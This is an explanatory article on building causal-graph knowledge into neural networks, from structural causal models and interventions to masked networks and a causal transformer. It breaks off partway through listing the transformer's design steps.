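# Causal structure as an inductive bias in deep learning: how much graph knowledge to build into a model

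## Inductive biases and causal graphs: the background

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever leads a learning algorithm to select some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers of adjustable numbers, already relies on several such biases, and causal structure could be another. A designer who knows that smoking causes lung disease, and that lung disease causes coughing, can build this into a network by restricting which variables it may use to compute which others. If the designer lacks or distrusts that knowledge, the network can instead let every variable depend on every other and learn the dependencies from data. There are many options in between, and researchers disagree about which are worthwhile. Their arguments draw on learning theory and causal inference, two fields that developed separately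 and use different terms.

### Why a learner needs a bias

If the training data are five points on a straight line, the line fits them perfectly, but so do infinitely many curves. Adding any multiple of (x − x₁)(x − x₂)(x − x₃)(x − x₄)(x − x₅) to the line gives a curve that still passes through all five points, because the product is zero at each of them, but that can be arbitrarily far from the line in between. The data alone don't determine which curve to choose. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) traces this observation to Leibniz, who remarked that some equation always fits ink spots shaken at random from a pen, and that we would call the equation a law only if it were simple. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another except consistency with the examples.

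The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learning algorithm needs inductive biases. Goyal and Bengio (2020) explain in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* that any learning algorithm generalises better on some distributions and worse on others, so no algorithm suits every problem. But *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks match it. The practical question is then which biases fit which problems.

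A bias can work as a hard constraint, which removes solutions altogether, or as a soft preference, which data can override. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the soft kind with a polynomial of high degree whose training penalises the coefficient wⱼ of the j-th power by γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1. High powers cost more than low ones, so the fit stays straight until the data give a reason to bend it. He also cites a standard bound that shows what a preference buys. With probability at least 1 − δ,

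R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Here h is the learned function, R(h) its expected error on new data, R̂(h) its error on the n training examples, Δ the range of possible errors, and P(h) the prior weight given to h before seeing the data. A function with a high prior weight needs fewer examples before its training error becomes a good guide to its error on new data. Goyal and Bengio similarly describe built-in structure as training data in disguise. They add that the faults of imperfect priors show most on large datasets, where built-in structure is less useful as a substitute for data but still constrains the learned function.

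The bound holds only if new data come from the same distribution as the training data. If the distribution changes, low training error does not guarantee low error on the new data, and the learner needs a further assumption about how the old and new distributions relate.

Vowels, Rochat and Akbari (2024), in *CaTs and DAGs*, divide inductive biases by what they restrict. A structural bias limits which variables may interact. A functional bias, such as a smoothness penalty, limits the shape of the functions that connect them. They class convolution as functional. This operation, common in image recognition, applies the same function, a small filter, to every patch of an image. Wilson describes convolution as an unrestricted network with some parameters removed, which keeps each computation local, and the rest forced to share values. Removing the links between distant pixels looks structural,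 at least within a layer, so the division is not entirely clean.

The division works well enough for causal knowledge, because a causal graph is an almost purely structural bias. It restricts only which variables may enter a rule, not the rule's form. If exposure causes disease, the rule from one to the other could be a straight line, a threshold or something only a large network could represent. Such restrictions are easy to build into neural networks. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, attention lets each element of the input draw on the others. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) shows that masking, which blocks attention between chosen pairs of elements, can impose a graph on this operation.

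### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A causal graph connects variables with arrows from direct causes to their effects, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. A variable's direct causes are its parents, its direct effects are its children, and its ancestors include all its causes, direct or indirect. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. In a graph where smoking leads to tar in the lungs and tar leads to disease, smoking is an ancestor of disease but not a parent. If the graph omits tar, smoking becomes a parent of disease.

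Schölkopf and von Kügelgen define causation by manipulation. X has a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X for which setting X to one gives Y a different distribution than setting it to the other. An arrow in a graph allows for such an effect, which may be very weak, while a missing arrow rules out any direct effect. Most of the knowledge in a graph is therefore in the arrows its author leaves out.

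A structural causal model adds the rules. For each variable Xᵢ it contains an assignment

Xᵢ := fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ),

where fᵢ is a function and Uᵢ is noise that stands for everything the graph leaves unexplained. The rule that produces Xᵢ from its parents and noise is the mechanism of Xᵢ. The sign := marks a direction. Disease produces a cough, and rearranging the equation so that the cough stands on the right does not make coughing produce disease. To generate data from the model, one draws all the noise terms and then computes the variables in causal order, parents before children.

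Most work assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another. This is a strong assumption, since it rules out hidden confounders, unobserved variables that influence two or more of the observed ones. Where it holds, each variable is independent of its non-descendants (everything it does not cause, directly or indirectly) once its parents are known, and the joint distribution takes a simple form. The rules of probability always allow

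P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) · P(X₂ | X₁) · … · P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁),

in any order of the variables. If the order puts causes before effects, every earlier variable that is not a parent drops out of its factor, which leaves

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

A causal graph can greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed to describe a joint distribution. Without assuming any structure, describing ten yes-or-no variables takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 probabilities. If the ten form a single chain, each causing the next, 19 probabilities are enough: one for the first variable and two for each of the others.

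Observational data alone often cannot reveal the graph. As Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, the chains X₁ → X₂ → X₃ and X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ both imply that X₁ and X₃ are independent given X₂. Specifying the direction of the arrows may therefore add information that no amount of observational data would contain, unless further assumptions about the functions or the noise help to determine that direction.

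### Conditioning and intervening

The direction of the arrows matters for predicting the effects of interventions. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to x from outside. It removes every arrow into X from the graph. In the structural causal model, it replaces the assignment for X with the constant x and leaves the other assignments unchanged. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, whereas gene B only shares a cause with it. Both genes predict the trait equally well in an undisturbed organism, but knocking out gene A reduces the trait, while knocking out gene B has no effect on it.

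The usual summary of an intervention's effect is the average treatment effect, the mean difference in outcome between setting a treatment on and setting it off for everyone:

E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)].

It generally differs from the simple difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people. Vowels and colleagues mention patients who choose between surgery and medication, where older patients more often choose medication and are also less likely to recover. Age is a confounder, with arrows into both treatment and recovery. Some invented numbers show how much it can distort the comparison. Half the patients are young and half are old, and 80% of the young and 20% of the old choose surgery. Among the young, 90% recover after surgery and 80% after medication. Among the old, 50% recover after surgery and 40% after medication, so surgery raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage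 points in both groups.

Comparing the patients without adjusting for age gives a different answer. Of those who had surgery, 80% are young, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. Of those who took medication, only 20% are young, so their rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 48%. The gap is 34 points. If we intervened to give everyone surgery, half the patients would be young and half old, and the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. Giving everyone medication would lead to a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. The average treatment effect is therefore 10 points, and the other 24 points of the gap come from age.

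In symbols, the two calculations differ in a single term:

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ P(age) · P(recovery | treatment, age)

P(recovery | treatment) = Σ P(age | treatment) · P(recovery | treatment, age)

with both sums running over the age groups. Conditioning uses the ages of the people who chose the treatment. Intervening uses the ages of the whole population, because it has cut the arrow from age to treatment. The correction works only if somebody recorded age, and if both treatments occur in every age group. It also depends on knowing that age is a cause of treatment. Had the third variable been a step between treatment and recovery, such as the shrinking of a tumour, holding it fixed would have removed part of the effect under study. A table of data looks the same in either case, and it takes the graph to tell an analyst which variables to adjust for.

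### Environments and kinds of shift

An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital or one state. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. In one environment 80% of the cows might stand on green pasture, and in another 90%. The association between cows and grass is strong in both environments but varies between them, and a network that has learned to recognise cows by the grass fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is a better guide because its relation to the label stays the same across environments, which is called invariance.

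Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. For inputs X and a target Y, researchers usually classify shifts by which part of P(X, Y) changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A hospital admits older patients; the risk at each age is as before |
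| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | An epidemic makes a disease more common; its symptoms are as before |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X), on the strict definition | Doctors lower the threshold for a diagnosis |

Definitions of concept shift vary slightly. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) holds P(X) fixed, whereas *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) requires only that both conditional distributions change. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also measures the size of a shift. It defines covariate shift through optimal transport, the most efficient way of moving one input distribution onto another, and then assesses concept shift by comparing the distribution of Y at the pairs of points that the transport matches.

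The direction of causation largely determines which of these definitions is plausible, although none of them mentions causes. If X causes Y, then P(Y | X) is a mechanism that can stay the same when the distribution of X changes, which is covariate shift. If Y causes X, as a disease causes symptoms, the mechanism is P(X | Y), and a change in how common the disease is produces label shift. It also changes P(Y | X), since a cough is stronger evidence of influenza during an epidemic. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) notes that anyone who assumes covariate shift also makes causal assumptions, stated or not. The inputs in real tables tend to include both causes and effects of the target, so the same change in the world may be one kind of shift for a model that uses some of the columns and another kind for a model that uses them all.

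### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Causal graphs are relevant to distribution shift through the principle of independent mechanisms. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues state that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. This independence applies to the rules that produce the variables, so the variables themselves may still be strongly correlated.

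Their example is a set of weather stations, each with an altitude A that affects its average temperature T. Austria and Switzerland have different spreads of altitude, so P(A) differs between them, but P(T | A) should be nearly equal because the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both. If we instead factorise the joint distribution as P(T) · P(A | T), both factors change even though only the altitudes differ, since by Bayes' rule P(A | T) = P(T | A) · P(A) / P(T), which contains P(A). Only a model built in the causal direction can therefore keep one of its two factors when it moves from one country to the other.

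The same authors derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis from this principle. Under this hypothesis, small changes in a distribution tend to affect only a few factors of the causal factorisation. Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, infer that adapting to a shift then requires adapting only the mechanisms that an intervention has changed. The hypothesis is itself an inductive bias about how distributions are related, and it supplies the kind of assumption that the learning bound above lacks.

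It is harder to say how far to trust this claim. Its wording is cautious ("small", "tend to"), and a new hospital may well differ from the old one in patients, equipment and record-keeping all at once. Much also depends on which variables the graph contains. Between Austria and Norway, P(T | A) also changes, because Norway lies further north and the graph omits latitude. The physics is the same in both countries, but a cause missing from the graph has taken a different value, and within the graph this is indistinguishable from a changed mechanism.

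### The running example

Three variables are enough to follow most of the argument about causal structure. Let C be a person's exposure to some harmful substance, Y the severity of the disease it causes, and S the score on a questionnaire about symptoms. The graph is C → Y → S, and the equations are

Y = C + noise

S = Y + noise

where C and the two noise terms are independent of one another and each has variance 1. Arjovsky and colleagues use a system of the same form, with an adjustable variance for the first variable and for the noise in the second.

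The task is to predict Y. Its only parent is C and its only child is S, and the joint distribution factorises as P(C) · P(Y | C) · P(S | Y). A causal predictor uses C alone, while an all-feature predictor uses C and S. Rewording the questionnaire that measures S would change P(S | Y) but not the other two factors. S improves the prediction under the old wording but could then make it worse.

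## Degrees of graph knowledge, from none to a complete graph

In the running example, the graph was given. An analyst who finds exposure, disease and questionnaire scores as three columns in a hospital's records may know much less, perhaps only that the exposure came years before the other two. Even that rules out every graph in which disease or the questionnaire scores cause the exposure. Much practical knowledge about causes is partial in this way.

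### The scale of the choice

Three variables can form 25 acyclic causal graphs. Each of the three pairs can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which gives 3³ = 27 combinations, two of which are cyclic and so excluded. *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives 543 graphs for four variables and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten.

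Without any structure, a model of ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,023 probabilities. The graph also determines how far the model can reduce that number. If no variable has more than two parents, the earliest variable has no parents and needs one probability. The next has at most one parent and needs at most two. Each of the other eight needs at most four, one for each combination of its parents' values, so the total is at most 1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35. Many graphs satisfy the two-parent limit, so knowing that it holds does not identify the graph. Orden (2026), in *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) on n labeled nodes*, counts about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ such graphs on ten variables.

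### From no structure to a full model

The table lists the main degrees of knowledge and the number of graphs consistent with each. The time-order counts apply when one of the three variables, or five of the ten, came before the rest. The skeleton counts apply when the links form a single chain.

| What the analyst knows | What it rules out | Graphs left, 3 variables | Graphs left, 10 variables |
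|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (non-informative structure) | Nothing | 25 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| That the features cause the target | Arrows from the target to a feature | 12 | 6.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time order | Arrows from later measurements to earlier ones | 12 | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| A causal ordering of all variables | Arrows from any variable to one before it in the order | 8 | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| The skeleton | Links between pairs that the skeleton leaves unjoined | 4 | 512 |
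| The complete causal graph | Every arrow not drawn | 1 | 1 |
| The graph and the form of the mechanisms | Also every mechanism outside the stated family | 1 | 1 |

A non-informative structure lets every variable depend on every other. A network with this structure predicts each variable from all the rest. The structure is not a causal graph, because arrows in both directions between every pair would form cycles.

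Knowing which way causation runs between the features and the target helps a little. No arrow leaves the target if the features cause it, and no arrow enters the target if it causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The links among the features remain unknown in both cases. Neither case fits the running example, where C is a cause of Y and S is an effect, but an analyst who can label each feature separately learns much more. Knowing that C causes Y and that Y causes S leaves only two possible graphs, C → Y → S with or without an extra arrow from C to S. C is the only parent of Y in both, so these labels are enough to build the causal predictor.

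Time order leaves variables that were measured together unranked, whereas a causal ordering ranks all of them. *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021), a survey of methods for learning causal graphs, shows how to write a model in terms of such an ordering when the noise is additive:

Xⱼ = fⱼ(all variables before Xⱼ) + Uⱼ.

The true parents of Xⱼ are somewhere among the earlier variables, and fⱼ need not depend on the others.

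A skeleton is a causal graph with the arrowheads removed. For ten variables, it leaves fewer possible graphs than an ordering does, at most 10! = 3,628,800 even if every pair is linked. But it does not show which variables are causes and which are effects. In the running example, Y has links to both C and S, so a network restricted to the skeleton, like one that Scherrer and colleagues trained, would predict Y from both, as the all-feature predictor does. An ordering and a skeleton together determine the whole graph, since each link must point from the earlier variable to the later one.

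The complete causal graph specifies the parents of every variable. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that using it to predict interventions also requires assuming that the mechanisms not intervened on stay the same and that there are no hidden confounders. An analyst can go further and restrict the form of the mechanisms, for instance by assuming that every effect is linear.

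### Markov equivalence

Data can narrow the choice of graph. Under C → Y → S, exposure and questionnaire score are correlated but independent given Y, meaning that among people whose disease is equally severe, exposure does not help predict the score. The fork C ← Y → S and the reversed chain C ← Y ← S imply the same independence and no other. Graphs that imply exactly the same independences are called Markov equivalent.

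*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) begins with three graphs of these shapes and explains their equivalence by Bayes' rule. P(C) · P(Y | C) and P(Y) · P(C | Y) are two ways of writing P(C, Y), so anyone who has estimated one pair can calculate the other. If the noise in the running example is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the three systems below produce the same joint distribution, in which C has variance 1, Y variance 2 and S variance 3.

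| Graph | Equations (noise variance in brackets) | Mean of Y after do(C = 1) | Mean of C after do(Y = 1) | Mean of S after do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → Y → S | Y = C + noise (1); S = Y + noise (1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C ← Y → S | C = Y/2 + noise (1/2); S = Y + noise (1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| C ← Y ← S | Y = 2S/3 + noise (2/3); C = Y/2 + noise (1/2) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three fit data from a single environment equally well, however many patients the hospital records, but any two of them predict different results for at least one intervention.

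A fourth graph, C → Y ← S, has the same links but is not equivalent. Under it, exposure and score would be independent overall but dependent given Y. In the running example, exposure and score have a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, so even a modest sample rules this graph out. Verma and Pearl proved that, in general, two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links and the same cases of two unlinked variables with arrows into a third.

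Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the resulting classes by computer. The 25 graphs on three variables form 11 classes, and the graphs on ten variables form about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ classes, with an average of 3.7 graphs each. With unlimited data, an analyst could therefore typically narrow the possible graphs on ten variables down to a handful, provided there are no hidden confounders and no independence arises from effects that happen to cancel. The average is less encouraging for the graphs that people draw by hand, because it is dominated by dense graphs. Classes on ten variables typically have around 25 of the 45 possible links, and hand-drawn graphs are often much sparser. For a range of sparse random graphs, *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) proves that the number of equivalent graphs grows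 at least almost exponentially in 1/p, where p sets the density of links.

Assumptions about the mechanisms can sometimes make the causal direction identifiable. Suppose that C and the noise in Y are uniform, with all values in a fixed range equally likely. The spread of Y is then the same at every value of C, but the spread of C shrinks as Y approaches its extremes, because a very high Y requires both a high C and high noise. No equation of the form C = f(Y) + independent noise can reproduce that pattern, so the direction can be inferred from the data. *Causal Autoregressive Flows* (Khemakhem, 2020) proves that direction is recoverable in a family of neural network models where each variable is a function of earlier variables plus noise, which may be scaled by another function of those variables. Linear equations with Gaussian noise are an exception, as the table above shows.

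The assumed form may be wrong, and Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) warn in *Use What You Know* that restrictions of this kind can then lead to poor performance. They also give an example in which leaving the causal direction unspecified makes the prediction worse. They generated a treatment T and an outcome Y = 0.25T + Gaussian noise, and used a network trained on many different causal structures to predict the effect of setting T. The network produced an even mixture of the predictions for T → Y and Y → T. When they supplied the right direction, the prediction matched the true effect.

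### Missing links and missing directions

In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) describes the substantive assumptions in a causal diagram as "negative causal assertions", made by leaving links out. In his example, farmers fumigate the soil against eelworms to protect their oats. Leaving out the arrow from the eelworm population before treatment to the yield means assuming that those worms affect the crop only through conditions after treatment. Including the arrow would assume less, so Vowels and colleagues advise users who are unsure of their graph to include more arrows rather than fewer.

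Following that advice to the end gives a graph that links every pair of variables. Graph theorists call this a complete graph, meaning fully linked rather than fully known. In the running example, taking the variables in the order C, Y, S gives the arrows C → Y, C → S and Y → S. This graph still assumes a causal order, but it implies no independence. Its factorisation, P(C) · P(Y | C) · P(S | C, Y), holds for any joint distribution, so no observational data could contradict it. For ten binary variables, a complete graph needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 probabilities, as many as a model with no structure.

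Yet the fully linked graph determines the effect of every intervention. Setting Y to y removes the factor P(Y | C) and leaves P(C) · P(S | C, y), which an analyst can estimate from observational data. Pearl's formula allows this whenever the data include all the parents of the variable being set. On data from the running example, the fitted rule for S would put a weight of 1 on Y and 0 on C, so it would correctly predict that raising Y by 1 raises S by 1. The order S, Y, C gives another fully linked graph that fits the data equally well, but under it an intervention on Y leaves S unchanged. Gillispie and Perlman note that a fully linked skeleton on n variables has n! equivalent graphs. There is one for each order of the variables, so three variables have 6 and ten have 3,628,800.

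Pearl's point still holds in this case, since a fully linked graph on ten variables omits 45 of the 90 possible arrows, as well as hidden confounders. But missing arrows differ in how testable they are. If no arrow connects two variables, the graph implies an independence that data can contradict. If one arrow connects them, the absence of the opposite arrow is a claim about interventions, which observational data often cannot test.

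A causal ordering is more useful than its place in the table of degrees suggests. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, restate the known result that, without hidden confounders, adjusting for every variable that precedes the treatment in a correct ordering gives the right effect. *Marginal integration for nonparametric causal inference* (2014) treats this as a case of a broader rule, by which any set of variables will do if it contains all the treatment's parents and none of its effects. However, adjusting for extra variables that affect only the treatment can make the estimate less precise. Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, show that, given the ordering, a suitable neural network can recover the causal model, rather than just a single effect, from observational data and then predict the results of interventions.

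### Adjacency matrices and ancestor matrices

Programs usually take a graph as a table with a row and a column for each variable. An adjacency matrix has a 1 in row i and column j if Xᵢ is a parent of Xⱼ, and a 0 otherwise. An ancestor matrix has a 1 there if Xᵢ is a direct or indirect cause of Xⱼ. For C → Y → S, the two matrices differ only in the entry for C as a cause of S.

| Cause | Adjacency: C | Adjacency: Y | Adjacency: S | Ancestor: C | Ancestor: Y | Ancestor: S |
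|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reuter and colleagues give the conversion from the adjacency matrix A to the ancestor matrix T:

T = sgn(A + A² + A³ + …).

The entries of A² count the two-step paths between each pair of variables, the entries of A³ count the three-step paths, and sgn turns every positive count into a 1. In the example, A² contains a single 1, for the path from C through Y to S.

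An ancestor matrix alone is not enough to recover the adjacency matrix. For example, adding an arrow from C to S changes the adjacency matrix but leaves the ancestor matrix unchanged. The 25 graphs on three variables have only 19 distinct ancestor matrices. For ten variables, *Number of partially ordered sets ("posets") with n labeled elements*, also in the OEIS, gives about 6.6 × 10¹² ancestor matrices, so each is compatible with some 630,000 graphs on average. Reuter and colleagues point out that observational data could in principle supply the missing information. Under standard assumptions, unlimited data reveal the skeleton, and the ancestor matrix then gives the direction of each link.

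Experts can more often supply an ancestor matrix than an adjacency matrix. Smoking uncontroversially causes cancer, as Reuter and colleagues remark, but a close look at the biology shows that it does not do so directly. Directness also depends on which other variables are in the table, and an expert asked about one pair at a time cannot take those into account. Vashishtha and colleagues prove that pairwise questions therefore fail to recover the exact graph even when the expert is perfect. If we ask "does A cause B?" for every pair and draw an arrow for each yes, the order is always correct, but the graph has an extra arrow for every effect that is only indirect. A chain of ten variables gets 36 extra arrows alongside the 9 real ones.

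Real experts also make mistakes. When Vashishtha and colleagues asked language models about pairs of variables, the answers often formed cycles. Asking about three variables at a time and combining the answers by vote produced fewer cycles and a more accurate causal order. This method also improved the order obtained from human annotators.

Usually no one knows all the causal relations among the variables, so Reuter and colleagues propose a partial ancestor matrix, with 1 for "is a cause", −1 for "is not a cause" and 0 for "unknown". Dates alone can fill in many entries with −1, because Xⱼ is not a cause of Xᵢ if Xᵢ came first. The entry for the opposite direction stays at 0, since coming first does not make a variable a cause. The matrix can also express unconfoundedness, the assumption that the recorded features account for all the confounding between treatment and outcome. No single complete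 graph can represent this assumption, because it leaves the relations among the features open.

The analyst with three columns of hospital records can use the dates to enter a −1 for disease and for score as causes of exposure, which leaves 12 of the 25 graphs. Entering a 1 for exposure as a cause of disease leaves 7. Filling in a questionnaire does not make people ill, so the analyst can also enter a −1 for score as a cause of disease, which leaves 4. Of these, only C → Y → S has exactly the links that the data support.

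## Networks that obey a complete causal graph

An analyst who has settled on the graph C → Y → S can build it into a single network that takes exposure (C), disease (Y) and score (S) as inputs and predicts all three. Under the graph, the prediction for Y may depend only on C, and the prediction for S only on Y. The prediction for C cannot depend on any input, so it must be constant. An ordinary network trained on this task would copy each input to its own output and reach zero training error. To make the graph a hard constraint, the designer has to remove every path from an input to an output that may not depend on it.

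### Masked weights

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, and a weight of zero amounts to a missing connection. A mask is a matrix of zeros and ones that holds chosen weights at zero throughout training. A network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between inputs and outputs, then computes

hidden = g(x(W₁ ∘ M₁) + b₁)

output = hidden(W₂ ∘ M₂) + b₂

Here x is the row of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are the weights, M₁ and M₂ are the masks, b₁ and b₂ are constants, g is a nonlinear function, and ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Each entry of M₁M₂ is the number of paths from one input to one output. If an entry is zero, that output cannot depend on that input, whatever the weights are.

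*MADE* (2015) applied such masks to an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, so that each output depends only on variables earlier in a given order. *Inference Networks for Sequential Monte Carlo in Graphical Models* (2016) describes the rule for building the masks. Each hidden unit is assigned a number k and may receive only the first k variables in the order. An output connects only to hidden units numbered below its own position. With the order C, Y, S, a hidden unit numbered 1 receives C, and one numbered 2 receives C and Y. The output for Y connects to the first unit, the output for S to both, and the output for C to neither. A single pass through the network produces all three predictions. But C can still affect the prediction for S, so these masks impose only the causal order.

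*Graphical Normalizing Flows* (2020) brings in the rest of the graph. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that converts data into noise with a simple distribution, such as independent Gaussians. For the running example, an ideal flow is

u_C = C,  u_Y = Y − C,  u_S = S − Y,

which recovers the noise terms of the structural causal model. Each line needs only a variable and its parents. A graphical flow therefore restricts the conditioner, the part that decides how to transform one variable in the light of the others, to that variable's parents. *Deep Learning With DAGs* (2024) uses the same design with a causal graph that the analyst supplies.

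Running this flow backwards gives C = u_C, Y = u_C + u_Y and S = u_C + u_Y + u_S, so S now depends on the noise of all its ancestors. Javaloy and colleagues prove that in any flow that recovers the noise terms, the dependencies match I − A from data to noise and I + A + A² + … from noise to data, where A is the adjacency matrix and I is the identity matrix. A path from the noise of C to S is therefore allowed, but a path from the recorded value of C to the prediction of S breaks the constraint.

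Graphical flows hide the non-parents by setting those inputs to zero, which takes a separate pass through the network for each variable. In *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) avoid this by masking the weights. They look for masks whose product has zeros in exactly the same places as the adjacency matrix. Many sets of masks qualify, and finding the set that keeps the most paths is computationally hard, so they use a fast approximation. It assigns each hidden unit the parent set of some variable, repeating the sets until the layer is full, then connects each variable's output to every hidden unit that receives only that variable's parents. For C → Y → S with four hidden units, two receive only C and feed the output for Y, and two receive only Y and feed the output for S.

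An exact solver was too slow beyond about 20 variables, and its masks gave no clear gain in accuracy. The approximate method handled thousands of variables almost instantly. Chen and colleagues also used their masked network as the conditioner of a flow and compared this flow with one given only the causal order. In simulated linear systems of five and ten variables, the flow with the full graph predicted the effects of interventions more accurately at every training set size. Both flows had the correct order, so the gain came from ruling out links that the order alone would permit.

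Flows often stack several transformations, which can weaken the constraint. Chen and colleagues keep the variables in the same order at every step so that the graph holds throughout, but this preserves only the causal order, not always the graph. If A is the adjacency matrix, a step in which each variable depends on itself and its parents has the pattern I + A. Two steps give (I + A)² = I + 2A + A², and the A² term allows a variable to depend on its grandparents. *Learning Causal Normalizing Flows from Incomplete Data via Observed-Data Likelihood* (2026) uses a single layer of this kind, with masks that follow the adjacency matrix, so the problem does not arise. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) proves that a flow built around a known graph is a universal approximator for structural causal models, so a hard constraint on the links does not have to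 limit the form of the mechanisms.

### The causal fully connected network

Vowels and colleagues propose simpler masks for their causal fully connected network. The first layer uses the adjacency matrix A as its mask, and every later layer uses A + I, where I is the identity matrix. Wider layers use enlarged copies of the same patterns. The first mask has zeros on its diagonal, which prevents a variable from being copied to its own output. The identity in later layers carries forward what the first layer computed.

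For C → Y → S, with rows for inputs and columns for outputs, the masks and their product are

| Input | A: C | A: Y | A: S | A + I: C | A + I: Y | A + I: S | Product: C | Product: Y | Product: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product has a 1 in the row for C and the column for S, where A has a 0, because the grandparent C reaches the output for S through the hidden unit for Y. In general, L masked layers give A(A + I)ᴸ⁻¹, which lets each output depend on every ancestor up to L steps away. A deep enough network therefore enforces the ancestor matrix, and on this chain it permits exactly the same dependencies as a network given only the order.

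Other choices of mask give different results on the same graph.

| Masks in the two layers | Paths C to Y | Paths Y to S | Paths C to S | Paths from a variable to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MADE*, one hidden unit per number | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A, then A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A + I, then A + I | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A, then A + I (causal fully connected network) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Factorised to match A, four hidden units | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
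| A, then I | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why Vowels and colleagues could not use A in every layer. Doing so leaves only the path from grandparent to grandchild, which is the one path that should be missing. Using A in the first layer and I in the rest would obey the graph exactly, but it would give each variable a separate small network after the first layer. Factorised masks also obey the graph, and they let outputs with common parents share hidden units.

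The worked example in the paper's supplement does not reveal the extra path, because its graph has a direct arrow from X₁ to X₃ as well as the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃. X₁ is therefore both a parent and a grandparent of X₃, so the product of the masks has the same zeros as A. The supplement describes the connections between variables in later layers as a way for X₁ and X₂ to interact before they influence X₃. This is harmless in that graph because both are parents of X₃, but without the direct arrow the same connections would break the constraint. A variant in the supplement that feeds the input into every layer again has the same extra paths.

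How much this matters depends on whether the graph is right. If the graph is right, S is independent of C once Y is known, and a network with enough data learns to ignore C. With little data, it may fit a spurious dependence on C that exact masks would have excluded. If the analyst has wrongly left out an arrow from C to S, the network can still learn the missing link. That may improve its predictions, but the fitted model no longer matches the analyst's assumptions. In either case, the network can never use a variable's effects to predict that variable. An analyst who only wants to predict Y also gets an exact causal predictor, because Y has no grandparents in this graph.

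### The Causal Transformer

The second design of Vowels and colleagues, published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, builds the graph into attention. Liu, Bellamy and Beam (2024) had also put a causal graph into a transformer's attention to estimate treatment effects. In ordinary self-attention, each element of the input produces a query, a key and a value. How well one element's query matches another's key determines how much of the second element's value passes to the first. The query for Y comes from Y itself, so masking the links between variables would not be enough to keep Y out of its own prediction.

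The Causal Transformer removes this problem in four steps.

1. A separate linear layer converts each variable into a vector, or embedding, so no variables mix at this stage. A variable can be a single number or a whole set of questionnaire answers. The embedding needs more than one dimension, because the network otherwise struggled to separate the contributions of different variables.
2. Each variable gets a slot in which the network builds up its prediction. The slot starts from a learned query that is the same for every patient and contains no data.
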